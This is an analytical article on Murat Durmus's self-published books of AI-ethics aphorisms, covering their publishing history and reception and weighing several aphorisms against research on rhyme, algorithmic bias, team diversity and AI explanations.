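# Murat Durmus's "The AI Thought Book" and its aphorisms on AI ethics

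## The author, the book and its readers

*The AI Thought Book: Inspirational Thoughts & Quotes on Artificial Intelligence* is a collection of short texts by Murat Durmus, who runs an AI consultancy in Frankfurt am Main, Germany. Durmus published it as an e-book in March 2021 and reissued it in October 2022 as *Mindful AI: Reflections on Artificial Intelligence*, with the subtitle "The AI Thought Book Reloaded". Both versions combine essays and reference material with aphorisms, which are short, self-contained statements of a general thought, given without supporting argument.

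Many of the aphorisms concern AI ethics, the study of what is right and wrong in building and using AI, and of who is responsible for it. Dubber, Pasquale and Das, in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, present the subject as a meeting of two fields that at first seem unrelated. AI is a set of computational methods, and ethics is the body of knowledge that helps agents decide how they and others should behave. Academic writers usually discuss these questions at length. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a scholarly introduction, uses case studies of real events, often with reference to human rights. The blurb of Durmus's *Mindful AI* covers similar topics in a paragraph. It describes "mindful" AI as systems whose builders attend to fairness, transparency, accountability and human rights, and look for biases and unintended consequences.

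### Durmus and his business

Durmus founded his company, AISOMA, in July 2017, according to *Murat Durmus*, his profile on Thinkers360, a directory of business speakers and consultants. Clutch, a directory of service companies, lists AISOMA with two to nine employees, a minimum project size of $5,000, an hourly rate of $100 to $149 and no client reviews. The company advertises "vendor neutral" advice on machine learning and related techniques, and tells prospective clients to expect gains in revenue and profit.

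Durmus warns about AI and also earns a living from selling it. In two articles on his Thinkers360 profile, dated one day apart in February 2020, he told businesses that those without even a plan for using big data and machine learning would lose their place in the market, and then asked whether companies need a chief AI ethics officer. Both messages are good for a consultant's business. So is his warning, in a November 2019 interview, against depending too heavily on one AI supplier, because AISOMA offers independence from suppliers. None of this makes his warnings false, and someone who builds such systems for clients may well see their faults earlier than a philosopher does. But his commercial interest is a reason to want evidence for what he writes, and aphorisms by their nature don't include any.

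Some of his work is harder to attribute to commercial motives. *Cognitive Biases* (Durmus, 2022) describes 169 cognitive biases, the habitual errors of human judgement, in 233 pages. It also has a chapter on algorithmic bias, which is systematic error in a computer system's outputs that disadvantages some group of people. In a note to readers, Durmus invites them to download the e-book for free and not to feel bad about it. He most wants to reach people who develop machine-learning algorithms and those who commission them.

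Durmus has written many books besides the one on biases. The Goodreads page for his *Cultivating Critical Thinking in an AI-Driven World* (2024) credits him with 66, though that probably counts translations and reissues separately, since Apple Books' page for *Mindful AI* (2022) shows both a German and an English version of his *The Library of the Dead* (2026). Some are technical handbooks. Alibris' *Murat Durmus* lists a primer on 42 machine-learning algorithms and a guide to common pitfalls, both with code samples. Others are collections of quotations. Leanpub's *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence*, the sales page for the 2022 edition on a self-publishing site, also offers volumes of sayings from famous physicists and psychologists, one on the poet Rumi and one on the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Lulu, another self-publishing service, lists *The AI Thought Book*, a collection of his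 own quotations, among his four main titles.

### From social media to three books

In the preface to the 2022 edition of *Mindful AI*, Durmus explains that he had been writing down thoughts and quotations on AI for some years, and that the response on social media and requests from friends persuaded him to publish them.

His earlier posts support this. In October 2020 he posted that AI is highly interdisciplinary and that people should therefore approach it in an "interdisciplinary and holistic way", according to his Thinkers360 profile. Five months later he included the same thought in the original, with "multidisciplinary" in place of the second "interdisciplinary". A German article from November 2019 on the same profile calls AI a transforming technology and not a revolutionary one, and the 2022 edition includes this in English as a one-line entry. At least some of the aphorisms are therefore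 older than the books, and some began as sentences in ordinary articles.

Thinkers360 lists the original as an e-book dated 23 March 2021. The listing includes a table of contents but no page count or publisher, and Lulu and Goodreads don't give these either. Durmus probably published the book himself, as he did his later ones, but no listing confirms this. Amazon sells the original under a longer title that mentions 13 colour illustrations and three essays, and the essays appear in the table of contents.

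The 2022 edition is much better documented. Goodreads lists Durmus's *Mindful AI* as first published on 25 October 2022, as a 202-page Kindle e-book. A paperback of the same length, measuring 14 by 21.6 centimetres, followed a day later through Amazon's self-publishing service. Lulu issued another e-book on 12 November, which Apple Books lists at only 97 pages. This version may still be complete, because an e-book's page count depends on its layout.

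Durmus dates the preface October 2022, nineteen months after the original, yet writes as if he were only now deciding to publish the collection. He most likely carried the preface over from the original and changed the date. The promotional text for the original already contains the preface's comparison of quotations to drops of thought, in slightly different words.

Durmus published a third book, *AI is much more than Technology*, on 20 March 2023. It has 246 pages and lists him as the publisher. Its title also appears as the second line of the Goodreads description of the 2022 edition, and its blurb describes the same mixture of quotations, essays and articles. The blurb also repeats an aphorism from both earlier books, which compares AI to a tsunami that "threatens to flood us if we are not mindful". A second aphorism, in the Barnes & Noble blurb, is that graduates of philosophy and ethics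 will be in high demand. It comes almost word for word from the February 2020 article on chief AI ethics officers. It is unclear how much else the 2023 book shares with the 2022 edition, but Durmus plainly reuses his aphorisms.

### What the 2022 edition contains

The table of contents of the 2022 edition lists the page where each part begins, and so shows how long each part is. The book is advertised as having 202 pages, of which 190 are numbered and about twelve are front matter.

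| Part | Pages | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thoughts: Artificial Intelligence | 1–16 | 16 |
| Thoughts: AI Ethics | 17–36 | 20 |
| Thoughts: Explainable AI | 37–42 | 6 |
| Thoughts: Philosophy | 43–46 | 4 |
| Thoughts: Data & Business | 47–52 | 6 |
| Thoughts: Education & Future of Work | 53–60 | 8 |
| Thoughts: Society & Humanity | 61–66 | 6 |
| Thoughts: Mix | 67–72 | 6 |
| A brief history of AI | 73–82 | 10 |
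| Three essays | 83–100 | 18 |
| Eight articles | 101–140 | 40 |
| Epilogue | 141–146 | 6 |
| Achievements in AI since 2010 | 147–176 | 30 |
| Glossary | 177–190 | 14 |

The eight groups of thoughts fill 72 pages, or 38% of the book's numbered pages. The largest group is on AI ethics. That group and the one on explainable AI, which covers methods for showing people why a system gave a particular output, take up 26 pages in total.

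Even 38% is an upper limit for the share of aphorisms in the book, because the groups also contain other material. Durmus includes bulleted lists of observations about the industry, such as that many AI systems use too much energy and that a few large companies dominate the field. He also includes short paragraphs under their own headings, including one on team diversity and one on the control problem, which is how to ensure that very capable AI systems do what people intend and can be corrected. These entries briefly give some reasons. The true aphorisms have few words per page. The whole text of page 1 is "I have done a terrible thing. I have demystified Artificial Intelligence." Counted in words, then, the aphorisms must make up well under a third of the book, and someone who reads it from cover to cover will spend most of the time on ordinary prose and reference lists.

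The three essays are "Artificial Intelligence: An attempt to define and distinguish", "5 Variations of Artificial Intelligence" and "Duplication versus Simulation". Each is five to seven pages long. Only the titles are public, so any account of what Durmus argues in them would be guesswork.

The eight articles vary in length. "The Criminal Potential of Artificial Intelligence" has 17 pages, nearly as many as the whole group of thoughts on AI ethics. "Can AI have a consciousness?" and "What is Singularity?" have two pages each, enough for little more than a sketch of the question. The others cover the case for regulating AI, chief AI ethics officers, employment and skills, how machine learning works, and "5 Algorithms that Changed the World".

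Durmus had already published articles with the same titles as three of the eight, and their summaries on Thinkers360 suggest what the pieces contain, though he may have revised the text for the book. In the article on employment, from December 2019, he argues that people should not assume they have plenty of time to think about the effects of AI, since even experts disagree about how fast it will develop. In the one on crime, from April 2021, he describes how criminals could use AI to predict how people or institutions behave and so find their weak points, to produce fake material for extortion, or to carry out acts too dangerous or too fast for a human being.

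Most of this structure comes from the original. Its table of contents has the same eight groups in the same order, followed by three essays, an epilogue and four appendices: the glossary, the history, the text on crime and the list of achievements. For the 2022 edition Durmus moved the history forward, turned the appendix on crime into an article and added the seven other articles, which total 23 pages. He may also have added or dropped aphorisms within the eight groups, since the table of contents would not show such changes.

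Little of either book can be read without buying it. Nine quotations from the original appear on a Goodreads page, Durmus's *The AI Thought Book Quotes*. Members of the site choose what to post there, so the nine are probably catchier than the average entry. The 2022 edition has a short free sample with the preface, the table of contents and a few pages from the first two groups of thoughts. Two of the nine quotations, the one about the tsunami and a remark that a system must ask why one point of data affects another, appear word for word in that sample. This shows that Durmus reused material, but the couple of dozen aphorisms available are far too few to judge either collection as a whole.

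### Readers and reviews

Few people have left any record of reading the book. On Goodreads, the original has no written reviews and only six ratings, which average 4.17 out of five stars. One more rating, of one star, would lower the average to 3.7.

The Goodreads entry for the 2022 edition has seven ratings: four of five stars, one of four and two of two. The average is 4, or 4.8 without the two low ratings. Most readers may like the book a good deal while a minority do not, but seven ratings are too few to show this. The only review, dated 29 October 2022, four days after publication, consists of the word "Recommended" and a line that closely follows the book's own description. The shop Bookswagon has no customer reviews of the paperback, and ThriftBooks has no ratings for Durmus's *Mindful AI*. These figures exclude Amazon's ratings, which could be more numerous because Amazon prints and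 sells the paperback.

His book on cognitive biases seems to have reached more people. On Goodreads, 128 people have marked it as a book they want to read, against 26 for the 2022 edition of *The AI Thought Book*. Leanpub lists 95 readers for a longer version, *The Cognitive Biases Compendium*. These numbers are small, but they suggest that most of his readers don't come for the aphorisms.

The original got some attention when it was new. Thinkers360 lists a conversation about it on *The Ravit Show* in May 2021. For June, it lists a podcast of the Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law and an interview in French by Patricia Gautrin on myths and fears about AI. Durmus was the guest in all three, so they were publicity rather than independent assessments of the book.

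The book appears to have no press reviews or scholarly citations. One search each of a large preprint archive, the medical index PubMed, Wikipedia and the news found none. This is weak evidence, because the two research indexes cover philosophy and business writing poorly, but the contrast with other introductions to the subject is still clear. In the year the original appeared, Santoni de Sio (2021), in *Book review*, discussed the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's *AI Ethics* for an academic journal, and Reimer (2021), in *Book review*, recommended *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence*, by John Zerilli and six co-authors, to readers of the *LSE Review of Books* and praised its clear explanations.

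The way Durmus publishes probably explains much of the difference. An academic press has editors and a publicity department, and review editors know its list. A self-published book has none of these advantages, and booksellers sometimes add a caution. The Australian bookseller Readings, for example, tells customers for the 2023 book that it cannot guarantee the quality of titles that may be self-published. Such a book would likely go unreviewed whether its aphorisms were good or bad.

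## The aphorism as a way of writing about AI ethics

In most academic writing on AI ethics, the author states a claim, defines its terms, gives reasons and answers objections, so a critic can attack a particular step. An aphorism contains only the claim. Scholars have paid the form little attention. *The Universe in a Sentence* (The Millions, 2019) quotes Gary Saul Morson, who knew of university courses on the novel, epic and lyric but none on proverbs, witticisms and maxims.

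### What an aphorism is

Andrew Hui, who wrote *A Theory of the Aphorism* (2019), told Warburton in *The best books on Aphorisms* that an aphorism is "a short saying that demands interpretation". Hui ranks sayings by how easy they are to understand. Proverbs such as "out of sight, out of mind" are the easiest, and the pronouncements of the Delphic oracle are among the hardest. Philosophers' aphorisms fall in between, and take longer to understand than to read. The historian Pierre Hadot spent 40 years on Heraclitus's remark that nature loves to hide, and found at least five meanings in it. One is that the origin of things is hard to know, and another is that whatever is born wants to die.

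Hui's requirement that an aphorism need interpretation is stricter than the common definition, which covers any short, general statement made without argument. Some of Durmus's entries would fail Hui's test. In the 2022 edition, Durmus writes that we have seen only "the tip of the iceberg in AI", which needs no interpretation. "AI is an accelerator of evolution", from the same page, does need some, because the reader has to decide what is evolving.

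The line between aphorisms and proverbs is less clear. *Pot, kettle* (2020), a paper on the titles of scientific articles, defines proverbs as wise sentences that have become well known in a culture, but it then gives "all that glitters is not gold" as an aphorism, which most people would call a proverb. *Bez alata nema posla. Efekt rime u izrekama* (Tonković and Marković, 2025) draws a clearer line for Croatian usage, where an aphorism has a known author, while a proverb is anonymous and passed down through generations. By that standard, Durmus writes aphorisms.

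A slogan can have the same length and shape as either, but it has a different purpose. A company or movement repeats it so that people remember a product or cause, and doesn't need them to think further. Durmus sometimes comes close to writing slogans. "Be Mindful with Artificial Intelligence, otherwise, it will overtake you one day", which he placed just after the preface of *Mindful AI*, is partly an advertisement for the book's title.

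### Durmus's case for quotations

In the preface to the 2022 edition, Durmus defends the aphorism from personal experience. He devoured the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius as a boy, and they still inspire him more than 20 years later. He writes that quotations sometimes penetrate deep into the soul and give insights "that a hundred books can't". His aim for his own book is more modest. He wants to inspire readers or make them look at AI from different angles.

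The modest aim is easy to accept, but the claim about a hundred books is doubtful. A single sentence can change how people see a subject they already know. Warburton found Heraclitus's saying about never stepping into the same river twice superficial at first and "completely profound" on reflection. But much of the insight in such cases comes from what the reader already knows, and a newcomer to AI has much less to draw on than Hadot, who brought decades of scholarship to his few words.

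The warm response on social media, which helped persuade Durmus to publish, is good evidence that people enjoyed his aphorisms, but not that the aphorisms are true. People also press "like" because a post is witty or expresses their own opinion well, and those who disagree often scroll past.

### The comparison with Marcus Aurelius

Marcus Aurelius, Roman emperor from 161 to 180, wrote the *Meditations* as notes to himself and probably never meant to publish them. He was a Stoic, and Stoic teachers had been working out their ethics for more than four centuries. They held that only good character is truly good and only bad character truly bad. They thought health, money and reputation are worth having but don't decide whether a life goes well.

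One of his shortest notes is that the best revenge is not to become like the person who wronged you. On its own, this is a fine sentiment that readers may not share. For a Stoic, it follows from the theory that damage to one's own character is the only real harm, so an insult harms us only if we answer it in kind. Someone who disagrees with the note can therefore say which premise is wrong.

A Stoic who tells himself to pay attention knows to attend to his own judgements and the things within his power. Durmus's call to be "mindful" has no comparable theory behind it. The blurb's list of values, such as fairness and transparency, gives the word some content, but it doesn't help a developer when two of the values conflict. The lack of a theory matters more because Durmus is writing for strangers who may not share his assumptions, whereas Marcus was reminding himself of arguments he already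 knew.

Still, some great aphorisms have survived without a stated theory. Heraclitus's sayings survive only because later writers quoted them, sometimes to refute them. Confucius's disciples recorded his sayings, and generations of commentators explained them and argued over their meaning. Hui told Warburton that this commentary drove much of later Chinese thought. So readers can supply the reasoning an author leaves out, if enough of them work at it. Durmus's aphorisms have no such commentary, so each reader has to work out the reasoning alone.

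### A tsunami, a branch of philosophy and a joke

In his tsunami aphorism, Durmus rejects the milder description of AI as "a new wave of technology" and then warns of a flood "if we are not mindful". The comparison works well as a warning. Few people still picture water when they hear the worn phrase "wave of technology", and Durmus restores the image. A tsunami is sudden and huge, and it hits people who had no say in it, which is probably how many workers and citizens feel about AI.

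However, companies choose to build and sell AI systems, and people choose to buy and use them, whereas nobody can start a tsunami or call it off. If we take the image seriously, the only people responsible are those on the beach who failed to be mindful, and the companies are left out. This is awkward in a book that calls for accountability. People do bear responsibility in natural disasters, for instance for warning systems and building codes, but this only covers governments that fail to prepare, not whoever caused the flood. A badly built dam upstream would have been a better comparison, because the danger is as urgent and the dam has an owner who can be held responsible.

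Durmus's image of AI as a tsunami implies that nobody makes it, but he doesn't seem to believe this. He complains in the 2022 edition that a few large technology companies dominate AI and that it is becoming an instrument of power, so he knows that it has makers. The image is also hard to reconcile with his line that AI is not a revolutionary technology. Proverbs contradict each other too. The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth* contrasts the proverb that all things come to those who wait with the one about the early bird and the worm. Durmus would have had to resolve such contradictions in an essay, but he can print conflicting thoughts in a collection of aphorisms.

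The aphorism "AI is a branch of philosophy and not of computer science", from the 2022 edition, is false if read literally, mainly because the words "and not" exclude computer science. AI researchers write programs, train them on data and run them on computers, and most of them work in computer science departments or technology companies. The aphorism also conflicts with Durmus's own view of AI as interdisciplinary.

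A more defensible claim could be that AI is a branch of computer science whose practitioners can't answer some of its most important questions without philosophy. AI raises questions about intelligence, reasoning and knowledge that philosophers discussed long before there were computers, and Alan Turing published his 1950 paper on whether machines can think in *Mind*, a philosophy journal. Someone must also decide what a system should aim at and whose interests count, which programming skill can't settle. This claim is less striking, but a critic could argue with it. Durmus may well have intended an exaggeration, but while an expert will discount it accordingly, a beginner can't tell how much to discount.

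The third example appears only among the quotations from the original: "Probably the most promising AI Use-Case: Fighting Natural Stupidity with Artificial Intelligence". Durmus sets each word of "artificial intelligence" against its opposite. Woolfe (2021), in *Twitter and the Rebirth of the Aphorism*, distinguishes the aphorism, which expresses a general truth, from the epigram, which uses wit or irony and need not convey any truth. By this distinction the joke is an epigram. It can't be tested, because Durmus doesn't specify what counts as stupidity, how AI would fight it or which other uses he has compared. A testable version might be that people make fewer errors of judgement when they take advice from an AI system, but he doesn't claim this.

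The contrast dates back to at least 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott published "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". The stupidity was that of AI researchers, who named parts of their programs after human abilities, such as understanding, and then fooled themselves into thinking that the programs had those abilities. Unlike McDermott, who used the joke to introduce an argument, Durmus doesn't follow it with one.

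### Does good wording make a saying seem truer?

Aphorisms need some care if elegant phrasing makes people more likely to believe a sentence, because they consist of elegant phrasing without argument. Psychologists have tested this effect, mostly with rhyme. In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) asked people how accurately unfamiliar sayings described human behaviour. About 100 people took part, according to *Rhyming statements that you hear, they are seen as more sincere*, Coglode's short summary of the study. Some sayings kept their original rhyme, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", and others were reworded to remove it, for example by replacing "reveals" with "unmasks".

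People judged the rhyming versions more accurate. To test whether any change of wording makes a saying seem worse, the experimenters also altered sayings that had never rhymed, changing "rich" to "wealthy" in "Fools live poor to die rich". This made no difference to the ratings, according to Tonković and Marković. The advantage of rhyme shrank when the experimenters cautioned people to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning.

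McGlone and Tofighbakhsh had run a simpler experiment a year earlier, reported in *The Keats heuristic* (1999). They gave 60 undergraduates 30 sayings each, ten that rhymed and twenty altered so that they didn't. On a nine-point scale for accuracy, the rhyming versions scored 6.38, while the two kinds of altered version scored 5.15 and 5.33. The students found all the versions about equally easy to understand. All 60 answered no when asked afterwards whether rhyming aphorisms are more accurate.

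Later experiments found much smaller effects. Tonković and Marković repeated the 2000 study online with 153 young Croatian speakers, 50 little-known Croatian sayings and a seven-point scale. *Expressions such as “all for one, one for all” are perceived as more accurate* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2022) describes four experiments on a different device, the reversal of words in an A-B-B-A pattern. Each experiment had 186 to 206 participants, and the series switched from a nine-point to a seven-point scale. The averages for the reversals come from a poster by Kara-Yakoubian, Walker and colleagues (2020).

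| Experiment | Original wording | Altered wording | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rhyme, US students, 1999 | 6.38 | 5.15 and 5.33 | 1.23 and 1.05 |
| Rhyme, Croatian, no caution | 5.28 | 5.04 | 0.24 |
| Rhyme, Croatian, with caution | 5.19 | 5.10 | 0.09 |
| Word reversal, first experiment | 6.28 | 6.08 | 0.20 |
| Word reversal, second experiment | 5.04 | 5.00 | 0.04 |
| Word reversal, third experiment | 4.76 | 4.69 | 0.07 |
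| Word reversal, fourth experiment | 4.85 | 4.71 | 0.14 |

The second reversal experiment found no reliable difference. In the Croatian study, rhyme had a reliable effect overall, but the caution did not reliably reduce it. The gap fell from 0.24 to 0.09 among people who saw the caution, but a fall of that size could be chance, so it remains unclear whether a warning helps. Tonković and Marković point out that their caution was a single sentence that people read alone at a screen, whereas in 2000 an experimenter read out a fuller explanation.

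It is also unclear why rhyme has this effect. The usual explanation is that rhyming sentences are easier to process and that people mistake the ease for truth. Blohm, Dera and Willems (2023), in *Rhyme as reason*, tracked the eye movements of 54 people as they read Dutch couplets. Readers found the rhyming couplets more meaningful but generally didn't read them faster. Differences in reading time on the rhyming words explained only part of the effect.

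None of these experiments used sayings about AI, and the few Durmus aphorisms that are freely available neither rhyme nor follow the A-B-B-A pattern, so their wording probably gives them only a slight boost. Repetition may matter more. A meta-analysis cited in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* put the effect of having seen a statement before at about half a standard deviation, which psychologists consider medium-sized. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* lists studies that found the effect for opinions and moral judgements as well as trivia. Because Durmus reuses his sayings, a loyal follower may have read the tsunami aphorism many times, and some of its persuasiveness by then will come from familiarity.

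### What the form does well

Aphorisms are easy to remember. Warburton likes them because a reader can remember the whole text after closing the book. A developer who half-remembers a 30-page article on accountability may remember all of a one-line warning, and may recall it when it is useful. Generality seems to help. *You had me at hello* (2012) cites a survey about advice people had found memorable, in which an important factor was whether the advice applied to many situations. But generality also makes a saying hard to test. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh ask what would have to happen for "Woes unite foes" to be true, and whether a truce would count as uniting. One could similarly ask what would count as being flooded by AI.

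Leaving things out can also be a strength. Hui quotes Nietzsche, who compares an incomplete thought to a figure in relief that seems about to step out of the wall and so impels the viewer to finish it. On this view, leaving out the argument encourages readers to work it out themselves. Warburton adds that the aphorism has to be very good and that brevity alone is not enough.

Even a flawed aphorism can start a useful discussion. A manager who would never open a treatise on ethics may well read two lines about a tsunami, and a colleague can then ask who is making the wave. That question leads directly to responsibility and takes a minute to raise in a meeting. But somebody has to stop and ask it, and people rarely stop for long on social media, where Durmus found his first readers.

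## Aphorisms on bias, team diversity and explainability

Four of the nine quotations from the original make claims specific enough to check against research, and two of those concern algorithmic bias. Bias is systematic error, so a program that regularly underestimates women applicants is biased even if it makes fewer errors overall than one that misjudges applicants at random. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) lists eight sources of bias, including developers' own assumptions, records of past discrimination, unbalanced training data, and tests that leave out some users.

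The other two quotations concern the reasons behind a system's outputs. Developers can make the outputs explainable by building a model simple enough to read directly, or by adding an explanation to one that is too complex to read.

### "Racist" algorithms and racist people

Durmus tells readers not to fear racist people but to fear "racist" algorithms, which "have no conscience and are much more effective". His quotation marks around "racist" suggest that he doesn't think programs hate anyone. He seems to mean that a biased algorithm does more harm than a prejudiced person because it affects more people, more consistently, and has no conscience to restrain it.

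In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), the economist Sendhil Mullainathan compares two of his studies, one on human bias and one on algorithmic bias. In the first, from 2004, he and Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, half of which had distinctively Black names. Applicants with white names got 50% more calls for interviews. In the second, from 2019, he and three colleagues examined a program that helps health systems decide which patients need extra care. It rated Black patients as lower risk than equally sick white patients. Without this bias, more than twice as many Black patients would have received the extra care.

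Durmus is right about scale, since the health program had affected roughly 100 million people in the United States, far more than any hiring manager could. He also has a point about consistency. If one prejudiced manager rejects an applicant, the next may not, but a scoring program repeats its error in every hospital that uses it.

The point about conscience is weaker. The health program's designers used past spending on care to measure sickness because those figures were the easiest to get. But society spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. Mullainathan and his colleagues concluded that the manufacturer had not intended any bias. The designers and the managers in the résumé study presumably had consciences, but a conscience only restrains people who notice that they are doing something wrong.

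Mullainathan argues that bias in algorithms is easier to find and fix than bias in people. The résumé study took months of faxing applications and waiting for calls, and it could show only an average bias, not which firms were at fault. Testing the health program was a statistical exercise, equivalent to running it on hundreds of thousands of patients and comparing the results by race. The researchers and the manufacturer then each built a prototype that would remove the bias. By contrast, training people to overcome implicit bias has a modest effect at best. Communications of the ACM's *Keeping Algorithms Fair* quotes Mullainathan's view that a biased algorithm should make us worry even more about how humans currently decide.

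In the 2022 edition, Durmus comes closer to this position. He writes that algorithms have one advantage over people when someone tries to correct them, because they "do not take the whole thing personally". He also says that biased people and biased algorithms are both "wreaking havoc" and that we are replacing one evil with another. He may have thought so in 2021 too, but the original aphorism doesn't show it.

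However, a bias that is easy to fix can still go unfixed. Researchers need access to a program and its data, which a company may refuse. Mullainathan's optimism depends on regulation that he said the United States did not have in 2019. Companies would have to store the data they use to build and test an algorithm, and a well-funded agency with trained auditors would examine them. Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan expect algorithms to promote equity only "with the right safeguards".

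So Durmus's warning holds best for algorithms that nobody audits. Even for those algorithms, his advice not to be scared of racist people doesn't follow, because the health program's error came from unequal treatment by people.

### Is team diversity the easiest way to reduce bias?

In the original, Durmus calls team diversity "the easiest" means of reducing bias and also "one of the most effective". The best test of the second claim is *Biased Programmers?* (2020), a field experiment by Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues. They asked each of about 400 machine-learning engineers to write an algorithm that predicts people's maths performance from the biographical details on a job application. About 80% were attending a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers.

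Each engineer applied the finished algorithm to 20,000 new people, producing 8.2 million predictions in all. The data came from an international survey that tested adults' number skills, so the researchers could compare every prediction with a real score. They also entered some candidates twice, changing only the gender, to see whether the prediction changed. They randomly assigned the engineers to four groups.

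| Training data | Extra help | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biased sample | None | Baseline |
| Sample without the bias | None | Less bias, and more hours of work |
| Biased sample | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | Better accuracy, mainly from less variable predictions and not from less bias |
| Biased sample | The reminder and a plain guide to correcting the sample | Less bias among those who understood the guide, but most did not follow it and did worse than the group with only a reminder |

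The conference abstract, also titled *Biased Programmers?* (2020), describes the biased sample as a "dataset of convenience", made up of people who fit common expectations about who is good at maths. Cowgill and colleagues conclude that biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers, who worked harder and responded more to incentives when the data were good.

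The researchers found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased code. They also found no evidence that engineers who showed less implicit bias about gender and careers in a psychological test did so. These results cast doubt on the idea that hiring different people is enough to make a team fairer. But only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the experiment can't show much about those groups.

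Mixed teams did have one advantage. Two men tended to make similar errors, so averaging their predictions left most of the error in place, whereas the errors of a man and a woman were less alike and partly cancelled out. This made the averaged predictions more accurate, but averaging can't remove a bias that all the engineers have picked up from the same data, such as underestimating the same group. The findings are easy to misread, and VentureBeat had to correct the headline and text of its report on the study because it had misinterpreted them.

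The experiment also leaves out much of what a real team does, because the engineers worked alone and the researchers combined their predictions afterwards. Nobody could persuade a colleague that the data were bad, or ask for other data. Practitioners interviewed for *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) thought homogeneous teams were less likely to question the assumptions in datasets and requirements. De Souza Santos and colleagues heard similar things from 25 professionals on four AI projects at a software company operating in Brazil and Portugal. Someone on a more varied team could plausibly have objected to using spending as a measure of sickness. But the interviewees were giving opinions about their own teams, and neither set of interviews can show how biased the finished systems were.

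In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) put 54 software students into random pairs and asked each pair to discuss and rate 24 proposed features of an AI system for approving loans. Eight features promoted fairness, eight threatened it and eight were neutral. The researchers then compared the 13 pairs that included at least one LGBTQ student with the 14 that did not.

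The pairs with an LGBTQ student firmly rejected more of the unfair features than the other pairs, 5.23 against 4.29 on average, but gave top priority to fewer of the fair ones, 1.69 against 2.21. Together, that makes 6.92 good decisions against 6.50, out of a possible 16. The paper's title claims much more than these results support. The study was too small for significance tests, and a gap of 0.42 could easily be chance. Even a larger gap wouldn't show whether the mixture helped or whether LGBTQ students are simply more alert to discrimination.

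The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that a diverse team can help reduce errors and may notice problems that others miss. Nobody has shown that team diversity is among the most effective measures, and in the one large experiment better data mattered more. The claim that it is the "easiest" is also doubtful, since a firm has to recruit people and then listen to them, and a company as small as AISOMA has few posts to fill. Sending a reminder is much easier, though it did little to reduce bias.

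Durmus makes a better case in "Team Diversity", a short entry in the 2022 edition, where he writes that varied datasets are not enough to avoid bias and that teams should become more diverse as well. This agrees better with the research because it treats team diversity as an addition to good data and doesn't rank the two.

### Having an explanation and using it well

"Explainability is one thing; interpreting it rightly (for the good of society), is another," Durmus writes. As a testable claim, this could mean that explaining an AI system's output to people doesn't necessarily improve the decisions they make with it.

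*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Each participant judged 20 cases, deciding either whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which were right about 70% of the time. A quarter saw only the predictions, while the others also read the model's explanations, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

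The explanations made no reliable difference to how often people were right, but they did change how often people followed the AI. People followed it clearly more often when they saw neutral explanations than when they saw the prediction alone. Relying more on a system that is usually right did not improve accuracy, apparently because much of the increase came in cases where the AI was wrong. The researchers had not planned to compare those cases with the ones where the AI was right, so this finding is weaker evidence than the main result.

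*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a smaller increase in trust. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw its explanation. After they saw the answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their average confidence barely changed, from 3.66 to 3.61. After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose to 3.81 but their accuracy did not improve further. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, so they would probably have done better by accepting its answers.

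Some explanations do help. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with an AI system, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. The effect also depends on the reader. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) covers cases in which people had first disagreed with the AI. When the AI was right and gave a text explanation, people with no experience of AI changed their minds 76.7% of the time, compared with 51.1% for those with experience. Novices therefore gained more from good advice, but people who are easily convinced are also at risk when the advice is bad.

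Durmus is right, then, that an explanation is not enough, and this is the best supported of the four aphorisms. But he assumes that the explanation is sound and that only its interpretation can go wrong. A language model's fluent explanation of its answer may not describe what produced that answer, and then even a reader who interprets the explanation correctly will be misled.

His bracketed words, "for the good of society", add a different requirement. A lender could understand exactly why a program rejects certain applicants and use that knowledge to hide discrimination. The experiments measured whether people made correct decisions, which can still serve bad ends.

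### Asthma and the question why

In the fourth aphorism, which appears in both books, Durmus writes that recognising a connection between two data points is not enough, and that the system "must ask why one point affects another". He is distinguishing correlation, where two things tend to occur together, from cause, where changing one would change the other.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a case in which this distinction could have led to deaths. In the mid-1990s, researchers used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. They hoped hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One of their methods produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

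The pattern in the records was real. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment there worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthma patients home without the treatment that was keeping them alive.

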